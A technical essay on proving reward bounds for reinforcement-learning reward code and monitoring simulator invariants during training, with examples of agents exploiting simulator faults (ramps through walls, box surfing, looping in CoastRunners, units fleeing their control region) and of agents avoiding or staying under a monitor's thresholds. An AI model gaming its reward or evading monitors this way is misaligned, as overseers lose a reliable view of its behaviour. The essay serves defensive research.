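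Without z ≥ 0, speed has no interval bound. A puck 1,000 metres below the floor could move at 140 metres per second without breaking the energy limit, and a deeper one could move faster. The relational bound holds without the floor, because falling lowers the reward more than the extra speed raises it. At −1,000 metres, the fast puck's reward is about −930. If a collision fault drops the puck through the floor, the relational upper bound of 6.32 still holds as long as the energy limit does, but the interval bound of 10.10 does not. Benveniste and colleagues say that one contract dominates another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much, so the relational contract dominates the interval one. The floor is still necessary for a lower bound on the reward, which is 0 if height and speed cannot be negative.

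Raising the energy limit by one joule to allow for simulator error adds 1/9.81, or 0.10, to the relational bound and 0.15 to the interval bound. A suitable tolerance depends on how accurately the simulator conserves energy.

With a discount factor of 0.99, the relational bound limits the return to about 401 over 100 steps and about 632 over 1,000 steps. Both limits are probably higher than the puck could achieve, because reaching them would require the maximum reward at every step, and a real puck would soon rise or fall away from the best combination of height and speed.

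The method works less well if the agent can keep adding energy. With a 20-watt motor in place of the launcher, the energy limit would rise by 20 J every second and the reward bound by about 2 points. In a long episode, the analyst might get a better bound from the motor's top speed and the height of the ceiling.

### What a reward above the bound proves

A ⇒ G is logically equivalent to its contrapositive, "if G is false, A is false". If the puck earns 7 points in one step, either it had more than 50 J of energy or there is a mistake in the analysis or its implementation. For instance, someone may have changed the weight on speed from 0.5 to 0.8 without rerunning the analysis.

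A reward below the bound does not prove that the energy stayed within its limit. A puck sliding along the floor at 12 metres per second has 72 J of energy, well over the limit, but earns only 6 points. A check on the reward would miss this violation, so the monitor has to test the energy directly.

A tighter bound catches more violations. A stationary puck at a height of 9 metres has 88 J of energy and earns 9 points, which exceeds a bound of 6.32 but not one of 10.10. Writing the check as `not (reward <= 6.33)` instead of `reward > 6.33` also catches NaN rewards.

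A proven bound also settles where to clip the reward. A cap of 6.33 leaves the reward unchanged in every state that meets the assumption. If the puck ends up at 400 metres, the cap limits the agent's gain, and the unclipped reward can still be used to detect that the assumption failed.

### Assumptions that contradict each other

If no state can satisfy the assumption A, then M ∩ A is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every G. The contract therefore holds for any reward code and any bound B.

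This can happen by accident. Suppose an engineer moves the puck onto a platform 6 metres high, changes z ≥ 0 to z ≥ 6 and forgets to raise the energy limit. A puck at rest on the platform already has 58.9 J of potential energy, so no state satisfies both invariants. The analyser could then prove any upper bound on the reward, whether 6.32 or minus a million.

*ET*, the tutorial for the contract-based programming language Eiffel, has a rule against such contracts: an honest partner must be able to satisfy them. An SMT solver can check this for reward code. SMT stands for "satisfiability modulo theories", and such a solver looks for values that make a formula true or proves that there are none. Two queries are needed:

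1. Is there a state that satisfies A? The answer should be yes.
2. Is there a state that satisfies A and gives a reward above B? The answer should be no.

For the original puck, the solver could answer the first query with z = 3 and v = 2, a state with 31.4 J. For the puck on the platform, it would report that no solution exists, and many solvers can also return a set of conflicting invariants. Formulas with sines and cosines, which are common in robotics, are harder, and the solver may return "unknown". If it does so for the second query, the bound remains unproven. *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) mentions an earlier tool that used an SMT solver for the related task of checking that one contract refines another.

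Finding one state that satisfies all the invariants is not enough, because they can still conflict with the condition on a single branch of the reward code. Suppose the code adds 1,000 points when the gripper holds the ball, and the simulator counts the ball as held when the centres are less than 0.04 metres apart. Non-penetration keeps the centres at least 0.05 metres apart, so under that assumption the agent can never hold the ball. The analyser correctly ignores the 1,000 points and returns a low bound. In training, however, a soft ball that gives way slightly would break the assumption every time the agent held it. The analyst can find such conflicts by using the solver to find an allowed state in each branch. Testing the invariants on the environment's starting states and on recordings of ordinary behaviour also helps.

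### Bounds that depend on a learned model

Assumptions can come from a learned model as well as from physics. *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation* (Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri, 2023) introduces CAROL, a system that bounds an agent's total reward using a model of the environment that it learns during training. CAROL computes a lower bound because it is designed to show that a policy still performs well if an adversary slightly alters what the agent observes.

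Yang and colleagues explain the calculation with a two-step example. The state starts at 1, and the agent's action equals the state it observes. The next state is the old state plus the action, plus noise that averages zero, and the reward at each step is the state plus the action. Without an adversary, the agent earns 6 on average. Now let the adversary shift each observation by up to 0.5. Leaving the noise aside:

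- The first action lies in [0.5, 1.5], so the first reward lies in [1.5, 2.5].
- The second state lies in [1.5, 2.5] and the second action in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5].
- The total lies in [4, 8].

The policy therefore earns at least 4 on average, whatever the adversary does within its limits.

In a real task, CAROL pushes intervals through a neural network that predicts the next state and reward, and the network can be wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

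R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)ᵀ)C.

Here R is the true reward under the worst allowed adversary, and R̂ is the computed lower bound, averaged over N sampled runs of T steps. Var is the variance of the computed reward, and C is a constant. δ_E is the probability that the model's error on a given step exceeds a measured margin. The last term accounts for this model error. The experiments used δ_E = 0.1, which makes the factor in front of C about 0.65 after 10 steps and 0.88 after 20.

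CAROL produced better certified bounds than the methods it was compared with on four simulated robots, including the hopper, but the bounds weakened over longer runs. It no longer gave a good bound at 10 steps for the four-legged Ant, or at 20 steps for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Episodes in these environments typically last up to 1,000 steps. Yang and colleagues attribute the weakening to the accumulated effect of the adversary and the imprecision of the intervals.

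A contract for reward code avoids this build-up because it starts again from the invariants at every step. It also covers every policy, including those the agent has yet to learn, whereas CAROL certifies one policy at a time. However, the contract does not account for what the policy does, so it cannot show that a particular agent will earn much less than the bound. CAROL's assumption would be hard to defend when an agent exploits the simulator, because an agent that finds a fault may visit states unlike those on which the model's error was measured, as Ha and Schmidhuber's agent did in Doom.

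Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, obtain both upper and lower bounds on the expected total reward. For an upper bound, they look for a function h that assigns a number to every state and meets two conditions:

- In every state where the episode continues, the reward for the step plus the expected value of h in the next state is at most h in the current state.
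- In every final state, h lies between two constants, K and K′.

The expected total reward from a starting state s₀ is then at most h(s₀) − K, where h is roughly an upper estimate of the reward still to come. Zhi and colleagues train a neural network to serve as h, check the conditions, and train it further on any counterexamples. On four classic control problems, the bounds were close to simulation results. The proof requires known, deterministic dynamics and a closed and bounded set of states. The limits on the state are also environment invariants, so a fault that takes the simulation outside them would invalidate the proof.

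Later work has mostly extended such certificates to new settings or made them stronger. *Canopy* (2024) applies interval-based certificates to congestion control, which sets how fast computers send data over a network. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains agents for higher certified returns, which doubled in one version of a pole-balancing task. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, extend the bounds to measures that penalise variable returns. They found that training an agent to avoid risk generally improves its certificate until the agent becomes too cautious.

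Li and colleagues assume that the reward function is bounded, and analysing the reward code is a way to justify that assumption. The size of the bound can also matter. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) certifies agents trained on a fixed dataset that an attacker may have altered. Its lower bound on the expected return subtracts an amount proportional to bδ, where b is the largest possible return and δ is a small probability, so the certificate is worthless if b is infinite. For 1,000 undiscounted steps with the puck and δ = 0.001, bδ is about 6.3 with the relational bound and 10.1 with the interval bound.

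### Assume-guarantee reinforcement learning

The phrase "assume-guarantee reinforcement learning" already has another meaning. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Reinforcement Learning*, use it for training several controllers separately, each under assumptions about its neighbours. In one of their examples, each traffic light on a three-by-three grid learns to keep congestion at its own junction below a threshold, assuming that the adjacent junctions do the same.

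These assumptions are circular. If every junction is congested, every controller's assumption is false, so each controller meets its contract without clearing any traffic. Kazemi and colleagues avoid this circularity by induction, much as Misra and Chandy did. If all the junctions start uncongested, and each can stay uncongested for one more step while its neighbours are uncongested, then they all stay uncongested. The paper extends this argument to other goals that a finite automaton can describe. Each controller trains against an opponent that behaves as badly as the neighbours' contracts allow, and the paper combines the controllers' separate success probabilities into a lower bound on the whole network's probability of success.

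More recent work follows the same pattern. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent has a shield that blocks unsafe actions on the assumption that all other agents meet their obligations. Klukas and Neary (2026), in *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, split a team's task into contracts, each with a time limit and a required probability of success. In their chess-themed maze, a king can reach its throne only after a knight and a rook have held down the plates that open the gates. To their knowledge, earlier assume-guarantee methods for reinforcement learning lack the full structure of contract theory.

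In all of these systems, the assumptions are about other agents, which can be trained until they comply. A physics engine that breaks conservation of energy has to be repaired instead. Kazemi and colleagues generate the reward automatically from the contract, whereas the method for reward code takes an existing reward and bounds how large it can get.

Existing software for working with contracts includes *Pacti* (2023), which computes what follows when components with different contracts operate together. But no published tool appears to take reward code and a list of invariants and return both a proven bound and a matching monitor, so for now an engineer has to assemble the method from published parts.

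## Checking the invariants while training runs

A proof about the reward code establishes only A ⇒ G, the first half of Sokolsky and colleagues' contract. The second half, ¬A ⇒ alarm, is a requirement on the monitor. If both halves hold, at every step either the reward is within its bound or the monitor raises an alarm. An engineer who trusts a quiet monitor is relying on the second half, which is equivalent to "if there is no alarm, A holds".

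### A distance calculator with a silent error

Sokolsky and colleagues show how the second half can fail, using a small program that adds up the distance along a route. Its input is a list of GPS points, one per line, each with a time, a latitude and a longitude. The assumption fixes this format, limits latitude to ±90° and longitude to ±180°, and requires that times never decrease. The monitor runs inside the program, so it checks the numbers an input library returns, not the original text.

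They consider two versions of the program. One reads a number at a time and skips line breaks. The other reads a whole line and takes the first three numbers from it. Two changes to the input affect them differently:

- **A new sensor adds an altitude to every point.** The number-by-number version mistakes the altitude for the next time and the next time for a latitude. This soon breaks one of the limits, and the monitor raises a stream of alarms. The line-by-line version ignores the fourth number and still gives the right distance.
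- **The line breaks disappear.** The number-by-number version works as before. The line-by-line version reads the whole route as one line, keeps only the first point and gives a wrong distance. Every number it reads is within the limits, so there is no alarm.

A stronger check could catch the second problem. If the input ended with a count of its points, for example, the monitor could compare that count with the number of points it had read.

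A monitor for reward code can get wrong values if it reads the state through an interface that alters it. If a fault made the hopper's torso move at 30 metres per second, a monitor using Gymnasium's clipped observations would record 10 and compute a ninth of the true kinetic energy. The monitor should read the velocities directly from the physics engine.

### Missed violations and false alarms

Sokolsky and colleagues check their monitor against A before the program runs. They model what the library does to the input, then verify that every input satisfying A passes the monitor, so any alarm indicates a violation of A. Both versions of the distance calculator pass this check, including the one that fails silently when the line breaks disappear.

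The reward bound needs the converse, no alarm ⇒ A. Suppose the puck's energy limit is 50 J, but the monitor raises an alarm only above 60 J, to allow for numerical error. It never gives a false alarm, but it misses a puck with 55 J, which the bound of 6.32 doesn't cover. The simplest remedy is to prove the reward bound from the condition the monitor tests. With a limit of 60 J, the bound is 7.34, and it holds whenever the monitor raises no alarm.

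The monitor's own code can also be wrong. In *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees*, Baumeister, Dauer and colleagues extended Lola, a language for writing monitors, so that an engineer can state what a monitor assumes about its input and what its output must satisfy. An SMT solver then tries to prove that the output condition holds whenever the assumptions do. In one example, a monitor for an unmanned aircraft can trigger braking, a parachute or a new landing attempt, and the solver proves that it never triggers two of these at once. When they applied the method to aviation specifications, they found safety-critical errors, including wrong default values in calculations that use earlier inputs.

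A monitor that compares each state with the previous one could easily contain this kind of error, because the first step of an episode has no previous state. If the monitor uses zero as the default energy and the puck starts at rest on a platform 3 metres high, it will report an unexplained gain of 29 J in every episode. If it does not clear its memory between episodes, it will compare the puck's first state with its last state in the previous episode.

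### Testing each step against a model

Joint limits and energy caps apply to one state at a time. ModelPlex, part of the theorem prover KeYmaera X, generates monitors that compare successive states. It starts from a proof of A → [α]P, which means that if A holds at the start, P holds after every run of α. Here α is a mathematical model of the controller and the physics, so the proof doesn't cover a system that behaves differently from the model. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study on self-driving cars, explains that the monitor tests whether α could have led from the first of two observed states to the second. If it could, and A holds in the first state, then P holds in the second.

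Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, gives the monitor for a ball that bounces without losing energy. The ball has height x and velocity v before a step and height x⁺ and velocity v⁺ after it, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. The main condition is

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)².

The rest of the monitor requires that the ball starts the step at or above the ground and that its velocity changes in the right direction. Multiplying both sides of the equation by half the ball's mass gives the familiar law that the potential energy gained equals the kinetic energy lost. Platzer points out that a real ball violates the monitor because it loses some energy when it bounces. The proof was still correct for the model, which did not account for this loss.

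These conditions use exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. The tool VeriPhy translates the conditions into machine code and proves each stage of the translation correct. Without such a tool, a programmer would have to add a tolerance by hand, since rounding alone would make the equation above false.

The reward bound needs a monitor whose condition is true only when the proof applies, and ModelPlex monitors meet this requirement. Fulton and Platzer (2018) note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* that a monitor may still give false alarms if its derivation used steps that are not exact equivalences.

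### What the learner does when the model fails

Fulton and Platzer built two ModelPlex monitors into a learning algorithm called justified speculative control. Before each action, a model monitor checks whether the last step was consistent with the model. If it was, the agent must choose an action that a controller monitor accepts as safe. Otherwise, the agent may choose any action, because a proof about a wrong model no longer justifies restricting the agent.

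One test of the algorithm used simulated cruise control, where a car has to follow another without hitting it or losing track of it. With an accurate model and 100,000 training steps, the algorithm's policy did not crash from any of the 12,848 starting states. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return of each action in each state, crashed from 10,492 of them. But the safe policy followed steadily from only 473 starting states, compared with 72 for ordinary Q-learning, and fell too far behind from the other 12,375.

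Fulton and Platzer then made the simulation depart from the model by shifting the distance between the cars by two units with a probability of 5%. After 100,000 training steps, the monitored policy crashed from five starting states and the ordinary one from 10,561. In a variant, the agent also earned reward for returning to states the model described. This reduced the number of crashing states from 41 to 34 when the probability of a shift was 50%, and from 3 to 2 when it was 5%. Differences this small could be due to chance.

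Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a set of candidates. The algorithm drops any candidate that an observed step contradicts and allows only actions that are safe under all the remaining ones. In another cruise-control test, where an unknown factor changed the car's acceleration, the 2018 method crashed 204 times over 1,000 training episodes and the new algorithm never crashed. The safety proof requires at least one candidate to be accurate. If they are all wrong, the algorithm may drop every candidate, and then every action counts as safe because there is no model left to rule it out, just as any guarantee holds trivially under an assumption that no state can satisfy.

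A finite list of candidates doesn't help much when the unknown is a number or a curve. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) handle such cases with a shield, a monitor that replaces unsafe actions with safe ones. They prove the shield safe in advance for a whole family of models, and it becomes less restrictive as measurements narrow down the unknowns. In one example, a train must stop before a certain point, but its brakes may be weaker than the controller assumes. At 30 metres per second, a train with a guaranteed deceleration of 0.5 m/s² needs 900 metres to stop. If measurements raise that guarantee to 0.9 m/s², it needs only 500 metres, so the shield can let it brake later.

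The measurements are noisy, so each estimate needs a margin. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent measurements of the same quantity, plus σz/√n, is then an upper bound on that quantity with probability 1 − ε, where z depends on ε. For ε of one in a million, z is about 4.75. With σ = 0.5, the margin is 2.4 after one measurement and 0.24 after a hundred. The error probabilities of all the estimates must sum to no more than a fixed total. The shield also prevents the agent from choosing measurements by their values, because keeping only the favourable ones would make the bound false.

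The same approach could tighten a reward bound during training. The puck's bound is (E + 12.03)/9.81, where E is the energy limit in joules. If measurements of the launcher lowered E from 80 to 50, the bound would fall from 9.38 to 6.32.

However, all these methods treat the observations as correct and revise the model to fit them. When an agent exploits a simulator, the observations come from the faulty simulator. If one candidate model described a floor that gives pucks 32 J of energy from no source, the 2019 algorithm would keep that candidate and drop the correct one. An engineer could safely estimate unknown quantities, such as friction, but should keep conservation laws and non-penetration fixed.

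### A textbook invariant checker

Bista's textbook includes a much simpler monitor, a short Python function for simulated drones that provide a communication network. It takes the observations before and after a step, the action, a dictionary called `info` that the simulator fills in, and the configuration. It starts with an empty list of violations and makes six checks:

1. **Battery range.** The lowest battery level must not be below 0 or the highest above 1, with a tolerance of one millionth.
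2. **Served users.** The number of users served must not exceed the number of users.
3. **Packet loss.** The share of data packets lost must lie between 0 and 1, with the same tolerance as for the battery.
4. **Latency.** The delay must not be negative. This check has no tolerance.
5. **Bandwidth conservation.** The sum of the bandwidth must equal the configured total to within a set tolerance. A sum that is too low also counts as a violation, so it has to include any bandwidth left idle.
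6. **Action log.** The simulator must have recorded the action it actually carried out, which may differ from the one the agent chose.

The function then returns the list. It would catch many gross errors at almost no cost, but it has several gaps.

It never uses the two observations or the action, and doesn't compare one step with the next. A battery that jumps from 20% to 90% in a single step without a charger passes the first check. The second check can miss double counting. Bista lists one form of this, assigning a user to several drones at once, among common simulator bugs. If the drones serve 60 of 100 users and the simulator counts ten of them twice, it reports 70, which is below the limit. The fifth check uses a sum that the simulator supplies, so it passes if the simulator reports the right total but lets the drones use more.

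The numerical checks also miss NaNs, just as `reward > 10` does. Writing the battery test as `not (battery_min >= -1e-6)` would fix this.

### Energy caps and energy balances

The puck example shows how comparing steps helps a monitor. A collision fault could throw the puck upwards from the floor while the launcher is off.

If the puck leaves the floor at 22 metres per second, it earns 11 points, well over the bound of 6.32. Its energy is 242 J, which is also over the cap of 50 J, so either check would catch the violation.

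If the puck leaves at 8 metres per second, the agent earns 4 points and the puck has 32 J, so both checks pass. The reward bound and the assumption the analyst used to prove it both still hold. But the agent has gained 32 J from the fault without supplying any energy itself. If it can trigger the fault again each time the puck comes to rest, it can collect far more than 50 J over an episode without the puck ever having more than 50 J at once.

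A step-by-step energy balance catches this. Let W be the work that the launcher does during a step and ε the tolerance. The balance requires

9.81(z⁺ − z) + ((v⁺)² − v²)/2 ≤ W + ε.

The left-hand side is the change in the puck's energy. Platzer's monitor for the bouncing ball uses the same quantity, but this monitor uses an inequality to allow for friction. For the puck thrown at 8 metres per second, the left-hand side is 32 and W is zero, so the monitor raises an alarm.

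If ε were zero, the balance would make the cap unnecessary. Adding up the inequalities for every step shows that the puck's energy can never exceed the total work done by the launcher, which is at most 50 J. With a tolerance, small errors can add up. If ε is 0.01 J, the balance allows an unexplained gain of 10 J over 1,000 steps, which would raise the reward bound from 6.32 to 7.34. Sims's swimming creatures gained energy from accumulated errors of this sort. A monitor should therefore test the cap as well as the balance. In the last row of this table, the launcher gives the puck 45 J and a fault then adds 0.009 J per step for 1,000 steps as the puck slides along a frictionless floor:

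| What happens | Reward | Energy | Reward bound | Energy cap | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault throws the puck at 22 m/s | 11 | 242 J | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Fault throws the puck at 8 m/s | 4 | 32 J | no alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Launch, then a slow gain | 5.2 | 54 J | no alarm | alarm | no alarm |

If the launcher had supplied only 20 J in the last case, all three checks would have missed the gain. The monitor would catch it by adding up the launcher's work since the start of the episode and comparing the sum with the puck's current energy, provided the tolerance is well below 9 J.

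The balance also depends on an accurate value for W. If the agent's action specifies 30 J and the simulator cuts this to 20 J, a monitor that uses the 30 J figure will miss up to 10 J of free energy. This is a good reason to record the action the simulator carried out, as Bista's last check requires.

### How often to check

Gymnasium's hopper takes four physics steps for each action, so the monitor can check the state after every physics step or only after each action. For the reward bound, checking after each action is usually enough, because the reward code reads the state only then. It is not enough if the reward code uses a quantity summed over the physics steps, such as the total contact force.

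Checking every physics step is better for finding faults than checking only after each action. A fingertip might sink into a ball during the second physics step, and the engine might push it out by the fourth, so a check after the action would find no overlap. If the push added energy, the energy balance would probably reveal it, but the engineer would not know where it came from. A balance over the whole action can also miss a fault. If a fault adds 10 J to the puck in one physics step and friction removes 10 J in the next, the puck's energy is unchanged over the action and the monitor reports nothing.

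The drawback is that the hopper's monitor would have to run four times as often. One compromise during training is to save the state before each action, check the invariants after it, and, if the check raises an alarm, replay the action one physics step at a time.

### When the monitor cannot read the whole state

In a simulator, the monitor can usually read the full state, even if the agent can't. On a physical robot, or with a closed physics engine, it may have only incomplete or inexact measurements.

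Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*, use a monitor with four possible verdicts. It considers every run of the system that fits both the observations and the assumption:

- If there are none, the verdict is "out-of-model", meaning that the assumption has failed.
- If all of them satisfy the property, the verdict is "satisfied".
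- If all of them violate it, the verdict is "violated".
- Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown".

The assumption can make up for missing observations. In one example, the property requires that event *a* occurs within the first 10 time units and that event *b* does not occur within the first 20. The monitor can't observe *b*, but it is given the assumption that *b* never occurs in the first time unit or within 10 units after an *a*. If it observes *a* at time 0, again between times 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16, it can conclude at time 16 that the property holds.

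Under this scheme, "satisfied" means that the reward bound holds if the assumption A is true, so the verdict alone does not guarantee the bound. Suppose the monitor can measure the puck's height but not its speed. A puck at 5.2 metres has 51 J of potential energy, which exceeds the energy cap, so the verdict is "out-of-model". A puck at 2 metres is consistent with the cap, and every state that respects the cap has a reward of at most 6.32, so the verdict is "satisfied". Yet the puck could be moving at 20 metres per second and earning a reward of 12. To guarantee the bound, the monitor would have to raise an alarm unless every state that fits the measurements satisfies A.

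This stricter rule is practical when the accuracy of the measurements is known. In *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020) trained agents on camera-like images and used an object detector to locate hazards. They assumed that the detector's error never exceeded a known distance and built that distance into the safety condition. If the agent chose an unsafe action, the system replaced it with a random safe one. The agents entered no unsafe states in any of the four test environments. But Hunt and colleagues also assumed that their model of the environment's motion was correct, and nothing in the system checked this during training, so a simulator fault could have invalidated the guarantee without triggering an alarm.

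*Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to partially observable systems, so that the monitor accounts for uncertain measurements.

### Responding to an alarm

When a monitor raises an alarm, engineers still have to find the cause. In *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta monitored contracts in the driving simulator CARLA, including contracts about the environment. They give three reasons why an environment contract may fail. First, it may be too strict and rule out realistic behaviour, in which case the engineer should weaken it. Second, the simulation may have entered a situation that the engineer excluded on purpose, such as another driver behaving dangerously, which requires no change. Third, the model may contain a wrong constant. They don't list a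 faulty simulator because they use the simulator's data as the ground truth. Monitoring for simulator exploitation has to include that fourth cause.

Training usually can't wait for this diagnosis, so the engineer must choose an automatic response. No published experiments seem to compare the options for reward monitoring, but some of the options' effects are predictable.

Logging the alarm and continuing keeps the evidence and doesn't disturb training. But the agent still learns from the reward, so a fault that increases reward will become more common.

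Withholding the reward only for the step that raised the alarm leaves most of the incentive in place. The puck thrown at 8 metres per second stays in the air for about 1.6 seconds. Its energy is constant during the flight, so the balance holds at every later step. At 50 actions per second, the throw earns about 340 points before the puck lands, and withholding the first reward removes only 4 of them. To remove the incentive, the training code would have to withhold every reward from that step until the end of the episode.

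**Ending the episode** also prevents the later rewards, but the learning algorithm has to treat the end correctly. Bista gives the usual target for learning the value of a state as

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′),

where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state and d is 1 if the episode has ended and 0 otherwise. If the code leaves d at 0, as it might for an episode that runs out of time, the agent still gets credit for the 340 points it could have earned. With r = 0 and d = 1, the target is zero and the fault is worth nothing. This works when ordinary rewards are positive. If the agent instead loses a point on every step until it reaches a goal, a fault that ends the episode 100 steps early saves it 100 points, and it may learn to trigger the fault on purpose. A penalty at least as large as the points saved would prevent this.

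**Discarding the episode** keeps all its rewards out of training, so the agent learns nothing from the fault and has no reason to avoid it. If a quarter of episodes trigger an alarm, training needs a third more simulation to collect the same amount of data. The remaining episodes are also a biased sample. If a vigorous way of walking often triggers false alarms, the agent will seldom learn from it. Ending episodes can cause the same problem, as in mjlab's grasping example.

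Stopping training when an invariant check fails gives the engineer a chance to fix the simulator before the agent learns to exploit it. This is practical only if false alarms are extremely rare. With 4,096 copies of the environment running in parallel and a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm per copy at each step, false alarms alone would stop training about once every 244 steps.

A monitor can also wait for repeated violations before it responds. Lola makes this easy, and Baumeister and colleagues give the example of an aircraft above its altitude limit for more than ten readings in a row. Waiting suits a noisy sensor, but it would miss the puck's violation of the balance, which lasts only one step.

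A sensible policy would be to log every alarm with the preceding states and the original reward, end the episode with zero reward if ordinary rewards are positive, and stop training if the alarm rate rises, because we would expect a rising rate if the agent were learning to use a fault.

### Turning the monitor into part of the reward

Another response is to penalize violations. In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch proposes replacing a monitor's yes-or-no answer with a safety margin and adding that margin to the reward. For a monitor that checks the agent's actions, a negative margin means that the action will eventually lead to an unsafe state unless a safe fallback takes over, so the agent gets a warning before it reaches that state. Mitsch adds that how the margin is scaled can considerably affect learning.

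For the puck, the margin could be W + ε minus the change in energy, which is the amount by which the energy balance holds. Suppose the reward code subtracts half a point for every joule by which the margin is negative. When the puck is thrown at 8 metres per second, the agent then gets about −12 points for that step instead of 4. The agent still gains overall if the episode continues, because the flight that follows earns about 340. To prevent this, the penalty would have to be much larger, or the episode would have to end.

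The penalty is part of the reward code, so it needs analysing too. It never raises the reward and is zero whenever the balance holds, so the upper bound under A is still 6.32. But a large fault can now produce a very large negative reward, and a single value like that can disrupt training, as the placeholder of −1,000,000 did in the crystal generator. Capping the penalty prevents this.

A penalty for alarms also makes the monitor less useful as evidence. Training then favours any behaviour that avoids alarms, either by avoiding faults or by exploiting ones the monitor can't detect, such as energy gains just below the tolerance. An engineer could guard against this by leaving some invariants out of the penalty and only monitoring them.

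## The case for repairing the simulator and checking behaviour instead

Many exploits break no law of physics, so a list of physical invariants won't catch them. Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players on average. Dharna and colleagues conclude from this example that analysing the reward function alone is not enough, because the exploit also depended on the layout of the course.

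An engineer who takes this view would put less effort into invariants and more into fixing the simulator's faults and studying what trained agents do.

### Exploits in a game of hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo, with boxes, ramps and walls they could use freely. On each step, every hider earns 1 point if no seeker can see any hider, and loses 1 point otherwise. The seekers get the opposite. All rewards are zero for the first 40% of each 240-step game, when only the hiders can move. An agent that strays too far outside the 18-metre-square play area loses 10 points.

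The reward therefore never exceeds 1, whatever the simulator does, and an engineer can prove this without invariants. An exploit works by earning the ordinary reward of 1 more often, up to 144 times per episode, so any protection against exploits has to come from the monitor.

In early versions, the play area had no boundary. The hiders learned to grab a movable wall and run backwards forever, keeping the wall between themselves and the seekers. This breaks no joint limit or conservation law, and no solid bodies overlap. A monitor could have caught it by checking that no agent leaves the play area, but that is a rule of the game, and somebody would have had to think of it in advance.

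The researchers reported that the hiders also got rid of ramps by exploiting the way MuJoCo handles contacts. They pushed a ramp into a corner at just the right angle, and it went through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. This does break an invariant, because the ramp and the wall overlap as the ramp passes through. A monitor that checks ramps against walls at every physics step would almost certainly detect it. Responding is harder, because if the hiders do this while the seekers still can't move, every reward at that moment is zero. The benefit arrives later as ordinary points, so withholding the reward for the step that triggered the monitor would change nothing.

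After about 380 million episodes, the seekers learned to surf on boxes. They brought a box to a ramp that the hiders had locked at the edge of the play area, climbed the ramp onto the box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. Agents in this game move by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allows this even when they are not touching the floor, so an agent that grips the box beneath it moves the box too.

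Whether a momentum balance detects surfing depends on which forces the monitor counts as external. Suppose the agent applies 40 newtons forwards for 0.1 seconds. Ignoring friction, the combined momentum of the agent and the box rises by 4 kg·m/s. If the monitor counts the agent's force as external, that force accounts for the whole rise and the monitor reports nothing. A real rider could push only against the box, which would push back equally hard, so their combined momentum would stay the same. A monitor that counts only forces from the floor, the walls and other bodies would therefore report 4 kg·m/s as unexplained.

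The same monitor would raise an alarm whenever an agent moved normally, because the agent's force pushes against nothing even when the agent is on the floor. The monitor would need a rule that agents may push themselves only while touching the floor or something fixed to it. Even then, it would raise a false alarm if a seeker jumped from a ramp and steered in mid-air. The energy balance from the puck example doesn't help either, because the monitor would count the work that the agent's force does on the box as legitimate.

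Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists another exploit in which seekers could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. An energy balance might help detect this. A seeker running at 5 metres per second has enough kinetic energy to rise about 1.3 metres. If it rose 3 metres without pushing any further, the contact code must have added energy, but a rise of 1 metre could be an ordinary jump.

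Baker and colleagues describe their agents as very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies. They propose that future work find ways to generate environments that don't allow such behaviour.

### The humanoid that moved on its hips

The humanoid that learned to travel on its hips, with its feet almost always in the air, is an even harder case for a monitor. The algorithm that produced this gait, from *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also found less surprising ones, such as a fast jump with the left foot on the ground 30% of the time and the right foot 22%.

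The accounts of the hip gait give no sign that a joint passed its limit, that bodies overlapped or that the simulator created energy from nothing. A physical robot with the same shape and strength might be able to walk this way. If a monitor had checked the researchers' belief that each foot must touch the ground at some point, it would have raised an alarm because that belief was wrong, not because the simulator was faulty.

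Repairing the physics engine would not have helped either. The usual way to prevent such gaits is to end the episode when the torso drops too low, a rule the researchers had removed. Dharna and colleagues say this rule saves computing time and makes learning more stable, but also hides other workable ways of moving. Whether to restore it depends on what the engineer wants, and someone has to look at the behaviour to decide.

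### Rewriting the environment after each exploit

The hide-and-seek researchers stopped the hiders from running away by building walls around the play area and adding the penalty for leaving it. Samvelyan and colleagues made a similar repair to a set of battles in the video game StarCraft II, where each agent controls one unit. The agents had learned to run out of the region in which the training code controlled them, after which the game's built-in AI took over and fought fairly well. The researchers changed the code at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer take over.

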